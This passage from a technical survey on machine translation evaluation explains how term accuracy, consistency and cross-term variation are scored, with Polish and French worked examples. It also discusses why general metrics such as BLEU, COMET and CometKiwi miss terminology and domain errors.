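| 1 | The camshaft opens the valve. | *Wał rozrządu otwiera zawór.* |
| 2 | Check the camshaft for wear. | *Sprawdź wałek rozrządu pod kątem zużycia.* |
| 3 | If it is worn, replace it. | *Jeśli wał rozrządu jest zużyty, wymień go.* |
| 4 | The cams must be smooth. | *Krzywki muszą być gładkie.* |
| 5 | Do not file the cams. | *Nie piłuj ich.* |

Sentence 2 has the wrong term for the camshaft. Sentence 3 has the prescribed term where the English has only "it", and sentence 5 has the pronoun *ich* ("them") where the English repeats "the cams".

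| Term | Occurrences in English | Prescribed term in Polish | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *camshaft* | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| *cam* | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| *valve* | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Term accuracy is (1 + 0.5 + 1) / 3, or 83%. *Camshaft* gets full marks because the extra *wał rozrządu* in sentence 3 makes up for the one missing from sentence 2, but a mechanic could still take *wałek rozrządu* for a different part. *Cam* loses half its credit because the translation uses a pronoun that any Polish reader would understand. Checking each occurrence in its own sentence would catch the error in sentence 2 and give three correct out of five, or 60%, but it would still penalise the pronoun.

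The cap of 1 prevents a surplus of one term from making up for a shortage of another, but a surplus and a shortage of the same term can still cancel out. This is more likely when an entry has several targets. Suppose a finance glossary accepts both *Hong Kong Monetary Authority* and *HKMA*. If a translation has "Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA)" where the Chinese has a single name, that counts as two matches, so an error in the next mention would not lower the score.

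Averaging over terms also gives rare terms a lot of weight. One mistake in a term that occurs once reduces that term's score to zero, while one mistake in a term that occurs forty times reduces its score by 2.5%.

Scores with the same name may be calculated by different rules. *North Small Translate* applies the yes-or-no rule to the WMT25 finance documents as well as to the sentences, and the repair manual passage scores 100% by that rule. Its document scores are therefore not comparable with the official ones, although the texts and glossaries are the same.

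### Matching inflected forms

To find inflected terms such as *wału*, Semenov and colleagues search twice, first for the exact wording and then after lowercasing the term and the text and reducing every word to its lemma. They use the higher of the two results. In the repair manual passage, the second search matches *Krzywki* in sentence 4 with the glossary's *krzywka*.

The second search also accepts the ungrammatical *Nie wyjmuj wał rozrządu*, because it ignores word endings. For the 2026 task, the organisers developed a separate check on whether each term is grammatical in its context. WMT lists this check under overall translation quality, so a wrong ending doesn't lower the term score.

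The search can also miss good translations. German writers often shorten compounds that share an ending, so "consumption models and planning models" becomes *Verbrauchs- und Planungsmodelle*. Neither search will find *Verbrauchsmodell* there, because the full word no longer appears. Lemmatising software also makes mistakes, especially when it has little context, as with an isolated glossary entry. If it reduces the same word to one lemma in the glossary and another in the text, a correct term counts as a miss. Semenov and colleagues acknowledge that their search may not find every occurrence.

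Short terms cause the opposite problem. A program that looked for strings of letters instead of whole words would find *cam* inside *camshaft*. It would count *cam* four times in the repair manual passage instead of twice, which would lower the term's score from 0.5 to 0.25.

### Several source terms with one translation

Car writers call a steel wheel a *steelie*, and the Polish glossary for the 2026 task prescribes *koło stalowe* for both names. Suppose an English document has *steel wheel* three times and *steelie* once, and the translation has *koło stalowe* three times. Under the 2025 rule, *steel wheel* scores 3/3 and *steelie* scores 3/1, which the cap reduces to 1. Both entries get full marks, although the two English terms appear four times in total and their Polish translation appears only three times.

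WMT's organisers re-examined the success rate for 2026, and Liao and Melero report the new score as "lemmatised exclusive term success". WMT's task description doesn't state the rule, but the word "exclusive" suggests that each stretch of the translation can count for only one glossary entry. If so, the example needs four occurrences of *koło stalowe* for full credit, and *model* would not count as a match inside a longer term such as *consumption model*.

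A rule like this detects missing terms, but it also penalises sensible editing, as with the boot lid and the trunk lid. A system that follows the glossary must translate "a steel wheel (or steelie)" as *koło stalowe (lub koło stalowe)*. Liao and Melero's post-editing model tended to remove such repetitions. This did not affect the score in documents where enough copies of the term remained, but in others the model deleted a required copy.

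### Measuring consistency

*Term consistency* measures how uniformly a system translates the same source term across a text. Most measures need no reference translation, because they compare a system's translations of a term with one another. In 2022 Semenov and Bojar proposed choosing one of the system's own translations of each term as a *pseudo-reference* and checking the others against it. If r is the pseudo-reference for term t, then

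consistency of t = occurrences of t translated as r / all occurrences of t

and the system's score is the average over all terms.

According to slides from WMT (2023), the 2023 task used the system's first translation of a term as the pseudo-reference. For 2025, Semenov and colleagues used the most frequent translation instead. They also tried the first translation, which lowered the scores by only 0.02 on average. The first translation can never give a higher score, because no translation matches more occurrences than the most frequent one.

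The program has to find the translations of each term before it can compare them. Older tools for aligning words across languages had trouble with inflection, capital letters and punctuation, so Semenov and colleagues gave GPT-4o twenty worked examples and asked it to pick out the words that translate each term. It tended to return too many words, so a second program had to trim the answer. For "predefined", for example, GPT-4o might copy *valor predeterminado* ("predefined value") from a Spanish sentence instead of just *predeterminado*.

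Dahan and colleagues also compare each translation of a term with the previous one. They illustrate the difference with five translations of *neural network*, for which the glossary gives *réseau de neurones*.

| Occurrence | Translation | Matches the glossary | Matches the first translation | Matches the previous translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *réseau neuronal* | No | Yes | – |
| 2 | *réseau neuronal* | No | Yes | Yes |
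| 3 | *réseau de neurones* | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | *réseau de neurones* | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | *réseau neuronal* | No | Yes | No |
| Score | | 2/5 = 0.40 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 2/4 = 0.50 |

Comparing each translation with the previous one gives a score that depends on the order of the terms. The score would be 0 if the system had alternated between the two terms, starting with *réseau neuronal*, and 0.75 if it had switched only once, after the third occurrence. Comparing with the first translation gives 0.60 in both cases. A reader would probably find one switch less confusing than four, so the order-sensitive score is useful.

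*CoTERM* (2026) introduces a metric for how concentrated a term's translations are, based on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. The index is the sum of the squared shares. Here *réseau neuronal* has a share of 0.6 and *réseau de neurones* 0.4, so the index is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, regardless of their order.

A system can be perfectly consistent and wrong, as with *solicitud de extracción*. If it translates all five occurrences of *neural network* as *réseau nerveux* (a network of nerves in the body), it scores 0 against the glossary but 1 on each of the three consistency measures. A system that got the term right four times and wrong once would have lower consistency.

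In the 2025 task, consistency scores with the proper glossary ranged only from about 0.81 to 0.92. Semenov and colleagues conclude that the systems are quite stable in their choice of terms. Part of this stability may come from the formula, because a term that occurs once has only one translation and so always counts as consistent. Dahan and colleagues exclude such terms from their consistency scores. In their texts, about 40% of the concepts in a document occur only once.

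Semenov and colleagues also tried using the prescribed term as the pseudo-reference. Scores with the proper glossary then fell to between 0.5 and 0.8, and scores with a random glossary or none fell to between 0.2 and 0.4. This version separates the systems much better, but it no longer measures consistency alone, because a system that always uses the same wrong term scores 0.

### How far the measures agree

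For the sentence-level track, Semenov and colleagues used Kendall's tau to check whether the measures ranked the systems in the same order. An asterisk marks a statistically significant correlation.

| | BLEU | chrF++ | Consistency (most frequent translation) | Consistency (glossary term) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF++ | 0.81* | | | |
| Consistency (most frequent translation) | 0.26 | 0.39* | | |
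| Consistency (glossary term) | 0.20 | 0.36* | 0.54* | |
| Term accuracy | 0.22 | 0.39* | 0.49* | 0.96* |

Without ties, a tau of 0.39 means that chrF++ and term accuracy rank about 70% of system pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Someone who chose a system by chrF++ would often miss the one that follows the glossary best. Semenov and colleagues recommend that the task always include at least one term-specific measure.

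The figure of 0.96 means that term accuracy and glossary-based consistency agree on about 98% of pairs, which is not surprising because both depend on finding prescribed terms in the output. Semenov and colleagues suggest that researchers could use term accuracy alone, since it takes much less computation and doesn't require a language model to locate each translation. However, they would lose some of the information in ordinary consistency, which has a tau of only 0.49 with term accuracy.

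These results cover only the SAP sentences. Four teams entered the document track, too few for even a perfect correlation to be statistically significant. That is unfortunate, because consistency matters more in a document than in a set of unrelated sentences.

Agreement between two programs also doesn't show that either matches human judgement. Semenov and colleagues knew of no earlier work that compared automatic term scores with human judgements of terminology, and they proposed making that comparison in future tasks. *CoTERM* reports a strong correlation between its metric and human ratings. It also finds that the best systems on standard metrics are not always the best at translating terms, in line with the weak correlations in the table.

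### Valid variation

Both accuracy and consistency treat one form as correct and every other form as a fault. Authors and translators don't write that way. Dahan and colleagues studied how terms vary in two English–French collections on language technology:

- **Research papers.** The ParaNLP corpus has 32 English conference papers from 2002 to 2015, paired with French versions that appeared at French conferences.
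- **Talks.** The IWSLT2023 corpus has transcripts of ten presentations at a 2022 conference, with French translations. People revised both the transcripts and the translations.

Their glossary comes from INIST, a French institute for scientific information, and covers 1,642 concepts. In these texts, an exact search for glossary forms finds only about 62% of the terms that their full method finds. Lemma matching raises this to 82% in the papers and 87% in the talks. Most of the rest are *variants* (other names for the same concept) that the glossary doesn't list.

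Dahan and colleagues classified the variants using a typology that Cárcamo and colleagues published in 2025. The last two columns show how common each type is in the English texts.

| Type | Example | Papers | Talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred term | – | 72.3% | 74.5% |
| Graphical (acronym or spelling) | *intellectual property / IP* | 7.5% | 8.7% |
| Reduction | *European Union acquis / acquis* | 9.2% | 8.9% |
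| Expansion | *wear / normal wear and tear* | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Lexical (near-synonym) | *action for damages / claim for damages* | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Morphosyntactic (word order or grammar) | *contract of employment / employment contract* | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Combined | *coronavirus disease 2019 / COVID-19* | 1.3% | 1.5% |

Authors therefore use something other than the preferred term about a quarter of the time. A longer glossary would help only partly, because authors create many short forms as they write. They may introduce *automatic translation systems* and soon shorten the term to *translation systems*, and no glossary can list every such short form in advance.

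French texts also vary terms that the English repeats. In one ParaNLP sentence, the French reference translates *reported speech* first as *parole rapportée* and then as *discours rapporté*. Both are standard, and French academic style discourages repetition, but a consistency score penalizes the change. Without a glossary, all four language models that Dahan and colleagues tested repeated a single form.

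In another paper, *pitch* occurs 14 times. The glossary gives *tonie*, but the reference uses *hauteur* for pitch values and *mélodique* for pitch movement or a pitch pattern. Both translations suit their contexts, but both count as misses in term accuracy, and switching between them lowers the consistency score.

Dahan and colleagues conclude that machine translation varies terms less than human translators do, but their figures support this only for the papers. There, 34.4% of concepts have more names in the French reference than in the English, compared with 29.4% to 32.2% in the models' translations. In the talks, the difference is larger and reversed, with 15.8% for the reference and 29.9% to 35.0% for the models.

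The French text of the papers was also not written entirely by humans. Many sentences had no close match in the published French version, so the corpus's creators had software edit 4,928 sentences and translate another 1,381. The total slightly exceeds the 6,272 sentence pairs in the finished corpus, which suggests that software changed or wrote nearly all the French. The talks are better evidence of what human translators do, and in the talks the models varied their terms more than the translators did.

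### Cross-term variation

To give credit for valid variation, Dahan and colleagues propose a measure called *cross-term variation* (CTV). Accuracy and consistency treat *automatic translation system* and *translation system* as separate terms, while CTV looks at how they relate:

1. The program finds a preferred term in the source, such as *automatic translation system*, and checks that the translation is correct, in this case *système de traduction automatique*.
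2. It finds a variant of that term in the source and identifies its type. *Translation system* is a reduction.
3. It checks whether the translation has the corresponding type of variant. *Système de traduction* is also a reduction, so it counts as a success, although the glossary doesn't list it.

CTV is the share of variants that pass this test. An acronym, reduction or expansion should be translated as the same type of variant, while a near-synonym may become either a near-synonym or the preferred term. The measure leaves out morphosyntactic and combined variants because their translations are harder to predict.

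The labels come mainly from rules and GPT-4.1-mini. One of the researchers checked a sample of GPT-4.1-mini's labels and agreed with 84% of them. The method matched English terms to the right French words in 96 of 100 cases.

Dahan and colleagues tested four open models with between 8 and 22 billion parameters. Each model translated the texts once with a plain instruction and once with a glossary of preferred terms and their translations in the prompt. Each cell in the table gives the score without the glossary, then the score with it. Accuracy is the percentage of term occurrences translated with the form in the glossary.

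| System | Accuracy, papers | CTV, papers | Accuracy, talks | CTV, talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 22B | 79.3 → 87.9 | 72.8 → 67.0 | 71.3 → 84.5 | 85.7 → 74.2 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 79.9 → 85.4 | 72.7 → 68.5 | 72.0 → 78.4 | 85.7 → 81.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77.8 → 88.3 | 71.7 → 69.2 | 74.1 → 87.4 | 68.2 → 80.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.4 → 88.8 | 74.4 → 68.2 | 69.9 → 86.6 | 75.8 → 81.1 |
| French reference | 81.5 | 66.1 | 72.3 | 86.7 |

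The glossary raised accuracy for every model in both collections. Consistency, measured against the first translation, also rose, from 84–89% to 90–93%. With the glossary, all four models matched the prescribed forms more often than the French reference did, so a high score on this measure is weak evidence that a model writes like a human.

CTV fell for all four models on the papers, but on the talks it fell only for the two EuroLLM models and rose for Qwen and Llama. Dahan and colleagues, however, state that it fell for all the models and conclude that glossaries suppress valid variation. The talk scores are unreliable because CTV could evaluate only 2.7% of the term occurrences in the talks (roughly three per talk), compared with 9.4% in the papers (about 26 per paper).

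One cause of the decline on the papers is that the models applied the glossary's full terms to acronyms. They translated an English acronym or other graphical variant with the full preferred term 6% to 10% of the time without a glossary, and 15% to 18% of the time with one. Repeatedly spelling out *apprentissage par renforcement* where the author wrote *RL* for "reinforcement learning" is accurate but makes the text tedious to read.

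A lower CTV may not mean a worse translation. On the papers, the French reference has the lowest CTV of all, so the glossary brought every model closer to the reference by lowering its CTV. Dahan and colleagues attribute the reference's low score to the extra variation in the French, which gives more opportunities for a mismatch. They describe CTV as a diagnostic measure, not a measure of quality.

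The evidence that glossaries reduce variation of any kind is firmer. The share of concepts with more names in French than in English fell for every model in both collections, to about 25% in the papers and to between 19% and 25% in the talks. This moved the models further from the reference on the papers but closer to it on the talks. Some of the lost variation may have been incorrect, since *TermJudge* reports that glossaries improved academic translations by removing errors rather than valid variation.

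The consistency measure also affects how the reference ranks. On the papers without a glossary, the French reference ranks first of five if consistency requires the glossary's form, fourth if each translation must match the first, and last if each must match the previous one.

Dahan and colleagues recommend penalising variation in a translation only if it doesn't mirror variation in the source. This would help with acronyms and shortened forms, but not with *reported speech* or *pitch*, where the English term stays the same and only the French changes. They acknowledge that someone has to judge from the meaning whether such changes are valid.

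These results come from one language pair, one subject and fairly small models. Dahan and colleagues leave open whether stronger models would follow a glossary while losing less variation. A strong model might well keep *RL* as an acronym while using the prescribed term everywhere else.

### When a single form is required

Strict accuracy and consistency scores suit glossaries whose terms are mandatory, such as those for trademarks and safety instructions, provided that the program recognises inflected forms. They also suit software manuals, which should call a button by the name that appears on it, because a user who reads a synonym may not find it. Some industries go further and write in a *controlled language*, a version of a language with a fixed vocabulary and simplified grammar. The aerospace industry, for example, uses Simplified Technical English for maintenance manuals.

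For research articles and reports, where the glossary is usually only guidance, a strict count would favour a system that repeats the full term in every sentence.

Many real glossaries mix the two kinds of entry. A company may insist on its product names and care much less about other terms. If each entry said whether its form is binding, a program could apply the strict count to product names and accept reasonable variants elsewhere.

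CTV would be misleading for a binding entry. If the English version of a safety manual carelessly uses two names for one part, a good translator will use the prescribed term both times. CTV may give that translation a lower score than one that copies the inconsistency.

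## Why general quality metrics miss domain errors

A count of correct terms says nothing about the rest of a translation, so researchers also report a general quality score such as BLEU, COMET or CometKiwi. In principle that score should cover terminology too, since a wrong term makes a translation worse. The argument that it doesn't has four premises:

1. One wrong term is a small part of a segment, so it barely changes the segment's score.
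2. Neural metrics compare meanings, so a near-synonym of the prescribed term passes as correct.
3. Fine-tuned metrics learn from human ratings of news and similar text, so they are less reliable in other fields.
4. Most metrics score one segment at a time, so they can't detect a term that changes between segments.

Each premise concerns a different weakness, and a metric that overcomes one can still have the others.

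### A wrong term in a long segment

Suppose a German leaflet tells diabetes patients to inject 10 units of *langwirksames Insulin* once a day at bedtime. Here are a reference translation and two outputs, all invented:

- Reference: "Inject 10 units of long-acting insulin once a day at bedtime."
- Translation A: "Every night before going to bed, inject 10 units of long-acting insulin."
- Translation B: "Inject 10 units of short-acting insulin once a day at bedtime."

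Translation A changes the wording but not the instruction. Translation B has one wrong term, and a patient who followed it could have dangerously low blood sugar overnight.

BLEU measures how many word sequences an output shares with the reference. If pₙ is the share of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, then

BLEU = 100 × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

BLEU also penalises outputs that are shorter than the reference, but neither of these is. Ignoring capital letters and punctuation, the counts are:

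| Sequence length | Translation A | Translation B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 6 of 12 | 10 of 11 |
| 2 words | 5 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| 3 words | 4 of 10 | 6 of 9 |
| 4 words | 3 of 9 | 4 of 8 |
| BLEU | 42 | 70 |

The dangerous translation scores 28 points higher, because the paraphrase changes many words and the wrong term changes only one.

In a sentence this short, the wrong term still lowers the score by 30 points compared with a perfect match, but in a 100-word paragraph that otherwise matched the reference, the drop would be less than 3 points. Real translations differ from the reference in many harmless ways, and those differences would easily hide a 3-point drop.

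Neural metrics can have the same weakness. *LocQE* (Hämmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker, 2026) tested CometKiwi on localisation, the translation of software, product information and similar material for another market. In one German sentence, an error in a seven-digit number lowered the score only from 85.91 to 85.57. Across 534 pairs of translations that differed only in a long number, CometKiwi scored the correct version higher 85% of the time. But when translations also differ in other ways, a slightly smoother phrase could outweigh a drop of a third of a point.

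Meta-evaluation may not reveal the problem, because terminology errors are too rare to affect a correlation much. In the biomedical translations that Zouhar and colleagues collected, 10% of the errors concerned terminology, compared with 6% in general WMT texts. Both figures amount to about six terminology errors per hundred segments.

A control in the WMT25 evaluation task shows how much agreement is possible without checking the meaning at all. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, included a metric that receives only the translation, with neither the source nor a reference. It has no way to tell whether the insulin should be long-acting or short-acting. When the organisers compared translations of the same segment, this metric agreed with the annotators on 49.4% of pairs. CometKiwi, which does receive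 the source, agreed on 48.4%, and GPT-4.1 as a judge on 48.9%. (Pairs can also be tied, so 50% is not the chance level.)

*Omnilingual MT* (2026), a paper on translation for 1,600 languages, reports the same weakness, based on a manual comparison of metric scores with human judgements. The two mostly agreed, but the metrics did not always give the most weight to the words a person would consider most important.

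### Near-synonyms and wrong senses

Neural metrics partly solve the problem with the insulin sentence, because "every night before going to bed" should have a vector close to that of "once a day at bedtime". Translation A's score would then drop much less than it does under BLEU.

The same tolerance can excuse a wrong term. BERTScore, for example, matches each word in the output with the most similar word in the reference and averages the similarities. In simplified form, if ten words of an eleven-word translation match perfectly and the last is a near-synonym with a similarity of 0.9, the score is

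(10 × 1 + 0.9) / 11 ≈ 0.99

The near-synonym barely lowers the score. Even "long-acting" and "short-acting" may have similar vectors, since the two words appear in similar sentences.

*Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) tested this tolerance. The researchers introduced either an error or an acceptable change into existing translations and measured how far each metric's score moved. Every metric could distinguish a real translation from an unrelated one or from the same words in random order, and nearly all of them tolerated the acceptable changes. But they did poorly at detecting wrong tenses, substituted titles and words translated in their modern sense. The character 走 meant "run" in Classical Chinese and now usually means "walk", so a translation that uses the modern sense reads well and stays close to the right meaning. No metric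 in the study was reliable for every type of error.

Results from earlier sections fit this pattern. COMET scores barely reflected how disastrous the Galen translations were, and they did not change significantly when Berger and colleagues' model chose the editor's term more often. *TermJudge* also reports that quality estimation is insensitive to whether a system used a glossary.

Whether a metric should accept a near-synonym depends on the client. If the glossary is only guidance, the metric should accept *réseau neuronal* for *réseau de neurones*. But CometKiwi receives no glossary, and COMET receives only a reference translation, which doesn't show which terms are compulsory. A metric with a better model of meaning would still lack that information. It would probably distinguish long-acting from short-acting insulin more reliably, but it would also rate the two French terms as closer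 in meaning.

### Metrics trained on ratings of news

*Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022) concluded that fine-tuned neural metrics were better than BLEU and "robust to different domains", after testing them on news, e-commerce, social media and conversation. Most of the ratings used to train these metrics come from earlier WMT tasks, which often reuse the same kinds of text, so a metric may do well partly because the test resembles its training data. Zouhar and colleagues asked whether the result would hold in a field that WMT's ratings did not cover.

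The researchers chose biomedicine and used translations that 21 teams had submitted to WMT's 2021 biomedical task. The source texts were research abstracts, translated in both directions between English and German, Spanish, Russian, French and Chinese, and from Portuguese into English. Authors sometimes write the second-language version of an abstract themselves or use machine translation, so the researchers commissioned new reference translations. Other linguists checked these for errors, and translators corrected them. Forty-six annotators then marked errors in the references and the 21 systems' translations, with one person covering all versions of each document. The resulting dataset, *bio-MQM*, contains roughly 25,000 judgements.

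Only 28% of the biomedical segments contained an error, compared with 55% of the segments in WMT's general texts. But the biomedical errors were more serious, with more than half rated major or critical.

Comparing a metric's correlation on the two sets would be misleading, because correlation also depends on how good the translations are and how much they differ. Zouhar and colleagues therefore measured how far the other metrics exceeded a baseline in each field. The baseline was the average of the surface metrics BLEU, chrF and TER (which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference). These have no training data, so the researchers assumed a change of field would not affect them. The table shows Kendall's tau for single segments, with the lead over the baseline in brackets.

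| Metric | How it works | General WMT text | Biomedical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface average | Word or character overlap | 0.142 | 0.168 |
| BERTScore | Word vectors, no human ratings | 0.216 (+0.074) | 0.227 (+0.059) |
| Prism | Paraphrase model, no human ratings | 0.216 (+0.074) | 0.242 (+0.074) |
| COMET, trained on overall ratings | Fine-tuned | 0.309 (+0.167) | 0.284 (+0.116) |
| COMET, also trained on MQM | Fine-tuned | 0.328 (+0.186) | 0.249 (+0.081) |
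| UniTE | Fine-tuned | 0.301 (+0.159) | 0.249 (+0.081) |
| BLEURT | Fine-tuned | 0.214 (+0.072) | 0.100 (−0.068) |
| GEMBA | Prompted language model | 0.280 (+0.138) | 0.159 (−0.009) |

In biomedicine, every fine-tuned metric lost at least part of its lead over the surface metrics, and BLEURT fell below them. BERTScore and Prism, which aren't trained on human ratings, kept most or all of their lead. GEMBA's lead also disappeared, but the researchers couldn't explain why because nobody outside OpenAI knew what data its language model was trained on.

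Zouhar and colleagues point out that the version of COMET trained on overall ratings still had the highest correlation of any metric on the biomedical texts. Their study shows that COMET's advantage is smaller on medicine than on news, but it gives no reason to replace COMET with BLEU.

The baseline is the weakest part of the method because the correlations of the three surface metrics did not all change in the same way between domains. From general to biomedical text, BLEU's correlation rose from 0.134 to 0.213, while TER's fell from 0.140 to 0.100. If TER alone were the baseline, the best COMET version would have a slightly larger lead in biomedical text than in general text. COMET's lead over BERTScore, which doesn't depend on the baseline, shrank from 0.093 to 0.057.

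Biomedicine's vocabulary is also closer to that of WMT's texts than one might expect. Zouhar and colleagues divided the number of words two fields share by the size of the smaller vocabulary. Biomedicine averaged 0.436 with the four WMT fields, while those fields averaged between 0.486 and 0.582 with one another. But news and e-commerce share less vocabulary (0.349) than biomedicine and e-commerce do (0.369), so unfamiliar words alone may not explain the loss.

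To find the cause, the researchers retrained COMET themselves in three translation directions. They considered three explanations:

- **Forgetting.** A model might start out as a good judge of biomedical text and lose the ability as it trains on WMT ratings. But COMET was weaker on biomedical text at every stage, with no sharp drop.
- **A poor language model.** The model underneath COMET might not understand biomedical text. But further training on such text improved BERTScore, which uses the same model, and did not improve COMET.
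- **The wrong ratings.** COMET might simply need biomedical examples. With 1,000 biomedical judgements added to its training, its correlation rose from 0.287 to 0.313, and with 6,000 it reached 0.328.

The last result identifies the training ratings as the main problem and suggests a solution, but the improvement is modest. If ties are ignored, a rise from 0.287 to 0.328 means the metric agrees with the annotators on about 66% of translation pairs instead of 64%. Some of that gain may reflect the annotators or the translation systems more than medicine, because the additional training data came from the same project as the test data.

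### Later evidence on unfamiliar fields

Zouhar and colleagues tested one unfamiliar field and used different annotators and translation systems for it than for the general texts. In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026) collected 18,800 annotations in three language pairs, covering news and two technical fields. Within each language pair, the same annotators judged the same six translation systems in every field.

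A metric's agreement with human annotators has to be compared with how well annotators agree with each other, which varies by domain. Suppose a metric agrees with an annotator 65% of the time in both news and chemistry, while two annotators agree with each other 65% of the time in news and 80% in chemistry. The metric does as well as a person in news but clearly worse in chemistry. The metrics at first seemed robust, with segment-level agreement of up to 0.69, but most of that robustness disappeared when Schmidt and colleagues accounted for the variation in human agreement. In chemistry, metrics reached an agreement of 0.78 to 0.83, while humans reached 0.96.

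Averaging several annotators' scores removes much of their individual noise. According to Hämmerl and colleagues, the same study found that metrics tend to make correlated errors, so averaging several metrics would help less.

In the WMT25 evaluation task, Lavie and colleagues compared 48 metrics with human judgements in 16 language pairs. The table shows averages for the 14 pairs that had references. The segment score is the share of pairs of translations for which the metric and the annotator agree on which is better. The system score measures agreement on which of two translation systems is better, taking into account how certain each difference is.

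| Metric | Segments | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | 0.558 | 0.791 |
| chrF | 0.554 | 0.789 |
| BERTScore | 0.553 | 0.770 |
| COMET-22 | 0.539 | 0.709 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.530 | 0.711 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.489 | 0.849 |
| CometKiwi | 0.484 | 0.526 |

The top three metrics on single segments were all older methods that don't learn from human ratings. YiSi-1 compares word vectors, as BERTScore does, but gives more weight to rare words, which might help with specialised terms. Language models were best at ranking whole systems but did poorly on single segments.

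This looks like the pattern in biomedicine, since metrics trained on older WMT ratings lost their advantage on new material. However, specialised vocabulary was not the cause, because the texts were news, short stories, social media posts and video transcripts. The organisers had also chosen difficult sources, longer segments and a wider range of languages, and they write that they don't yet fully understand the result. The choice of texts may have helped chrF in particular, because people saved effort by judging only the half that the systems had translated most differently, as measured by chrF.

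The organisers changed the task again for 2026. According to WMT (2026), the references came from edited machine translation or from automatic generation and selection, whereas professional translators had written the 2025 references from scratch. This may matter for terminology because if an editor leaves an acceptable default translation in place, it becomes part of the reference, and a system that uses the client's term instead loses points. Hämmerl and colleagues note a related bias in commercial work, where edited references favour the system that produced the first draft.

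A new part of the 2026 task is to identify segments with no errors, which a company could publish without a human check. A single wrong term should disqualify a segment, however good the rest is. When a metric gives the whole segment one score, the correct text can outweigh a wrong term. This format avoids that problem, although a system still has to recognise the wrong term.

Machine Translate lists the 2026 findings under the subtitle *Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators*. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Their models give a score, mark the errors and suggest corrections from a single prompt. A practical advantage for specialised work is that a hospital or law firm can run such models on its own computers instead of sending confidential documents to another company.

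Text can be unfamiliar to a metric without being technical. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) studied translations tailored to a particular audience and purpose. Giving the models instructions about audience and purpose raised an LLM judge's ratings of their translations, but lowered chrF++ by 3.7 to 11.1 points and XCOMET-XL, a version of COMET, by 0.014 to 0.049. The judge and the metric disagreed on 21% to 50% of conversations and social media texts, and on about 10% of more formal texts such as how-to guides. The paper attributes the gap partly to rather formal references and partly to the lack of informal text in the metrics' training data. A translation that follows instructions about tone, like one that follows a glossary, moves away from a reference written without them.

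### Adapting a metric to a field

If the training ratings are the problem, a company can collect new ones, but bio-MQM shows how much expert time that takes. In *Toward Domain-Specific Machine Translation and Quality Estimation Systems*, Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami (2026) argues that quality estimation is even more vulnerable to unfamiliar fields than translation is, because a translation model can learn from any translated text, while a quality estimation model needs translations with reliable scores, which are scarce. Inaccurate scores send good translations to human editors, which adds to the cost. His solution combines training on data from the field with artificial examples. In earlier work, he and his colleagues produced such examples by machine-translating texts that already had human translations and scoring the output by how much it differed from the human versions.

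Hämmerl and colleagues use corrections that translators have already made. Their data come from clients of the translation company LILT and include technical documents, product feature lists and user interface text. On general WMT24 texts, CometKiwi scored the better of two translations higher 66.2% of the time. On the LILT data, it scored the edited version above the original machine translation only 53.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.1 did even worse as a judge.

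To adapt CometKiwi, they turned the corrections into two kinds of training data. The first is an artificial quality score, which measures how close the machine translation is to the edited version using chrF++. Because an editor may fix a serious error by changing a few characters, they subtracted 20 points whenever the editor had corrected a number, a web address or text that should have stayed untranslated. The second kind consists of pairs, each with an edited translation and the rejected original. If x₊ and x₋ are the metric's scores for the two, training minimises

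L = max(0, 0.02 − (x₊ − x₋))

The loss reaches zero once the edited translation leads by 0.02. The table shows what each kind of data contributes.

| Training data | Edited version scores higher | Better WMT24 translation scores higher | Correlation with translators' ratings | ACES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CometKiwi) | 53.1% | 66.2% | 0.107 | 17.9 |
| Artificial scores | 51.1% | 65.5% | 0.145 | 14.6 |
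| Pairs | 66.9% | 63.9% | 0.044 | 3.7 |
| Both | 59.6% | 67.6% | 0.135 | 12.0 |

When trained on pairs alone, the metric learned to choose between two translations of a sentence, but its scores fell into a narrow band and no longer showed which sentences had good translations. Training on scores alone had the opposite effect. Combining the two improved on the original CometKiwi in both respects with 15,000 examples, less than 1% of its original training data. But the combined version did worse on ACES, a collection of translation errors designed to test metrics, so adapting a metric to one field can make it worse at detecting errors in general.

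Even a perfect metric would not reach a 100% success rate, because some edits are a matter of taste, so 59.6% is not as poor as it sounds. When German-speaking language technology specialists compared a sample of translations, they preferred the human version 61% of the time and the machine version 14% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. Excluding ties, they agreed with the human editors in about 81% of cases.

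CometKiwi could not detect some errors, however it was trained, because of its tokeniser, which splits text into tokens. The tokeniser discards extra spaces and treats a non-breaking space, which French requires before some punctuation marks, as an ordinary one. Hämmerl and colleagues changed the tokeniser and added 5,000 examples of errors that are rare but annoy translators, such as wrong digits and missing capitals. On a test of these errors from the company's data, accuracy rose from 45.1% for the original CometKiwi to 89.6%. The added examples slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary edits, and the researchers suggest that simple rules may remain useful for the rare errors.

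The same applies to prescribed terms, which LocQE doesn't test separately. The adapted metric still receives only the source and the translation. It can learn which words software companies tend to choose, but if one client requires *pull request* and another requires *solicitud de extracción*, no single score for the Spanish term can be right for both. A program with each client's glossary can easily check whether a translation uses the required term.

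Another option is to build a different evaluator for each purpose. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes a low-cost process for choosing a language model and a prompt to suit a particular application. The prompt can also include the client's glossary.

### One segment at a time

A metric that scores each sentence separately can't detect inconsistent terms. Suppose a repair manual uses *wał rozrządu* for the camshaft in half its sentences and *wałek rozrządu* in the other half. If the metric accepts both terms, every sentence gets a good score and so does the manual.

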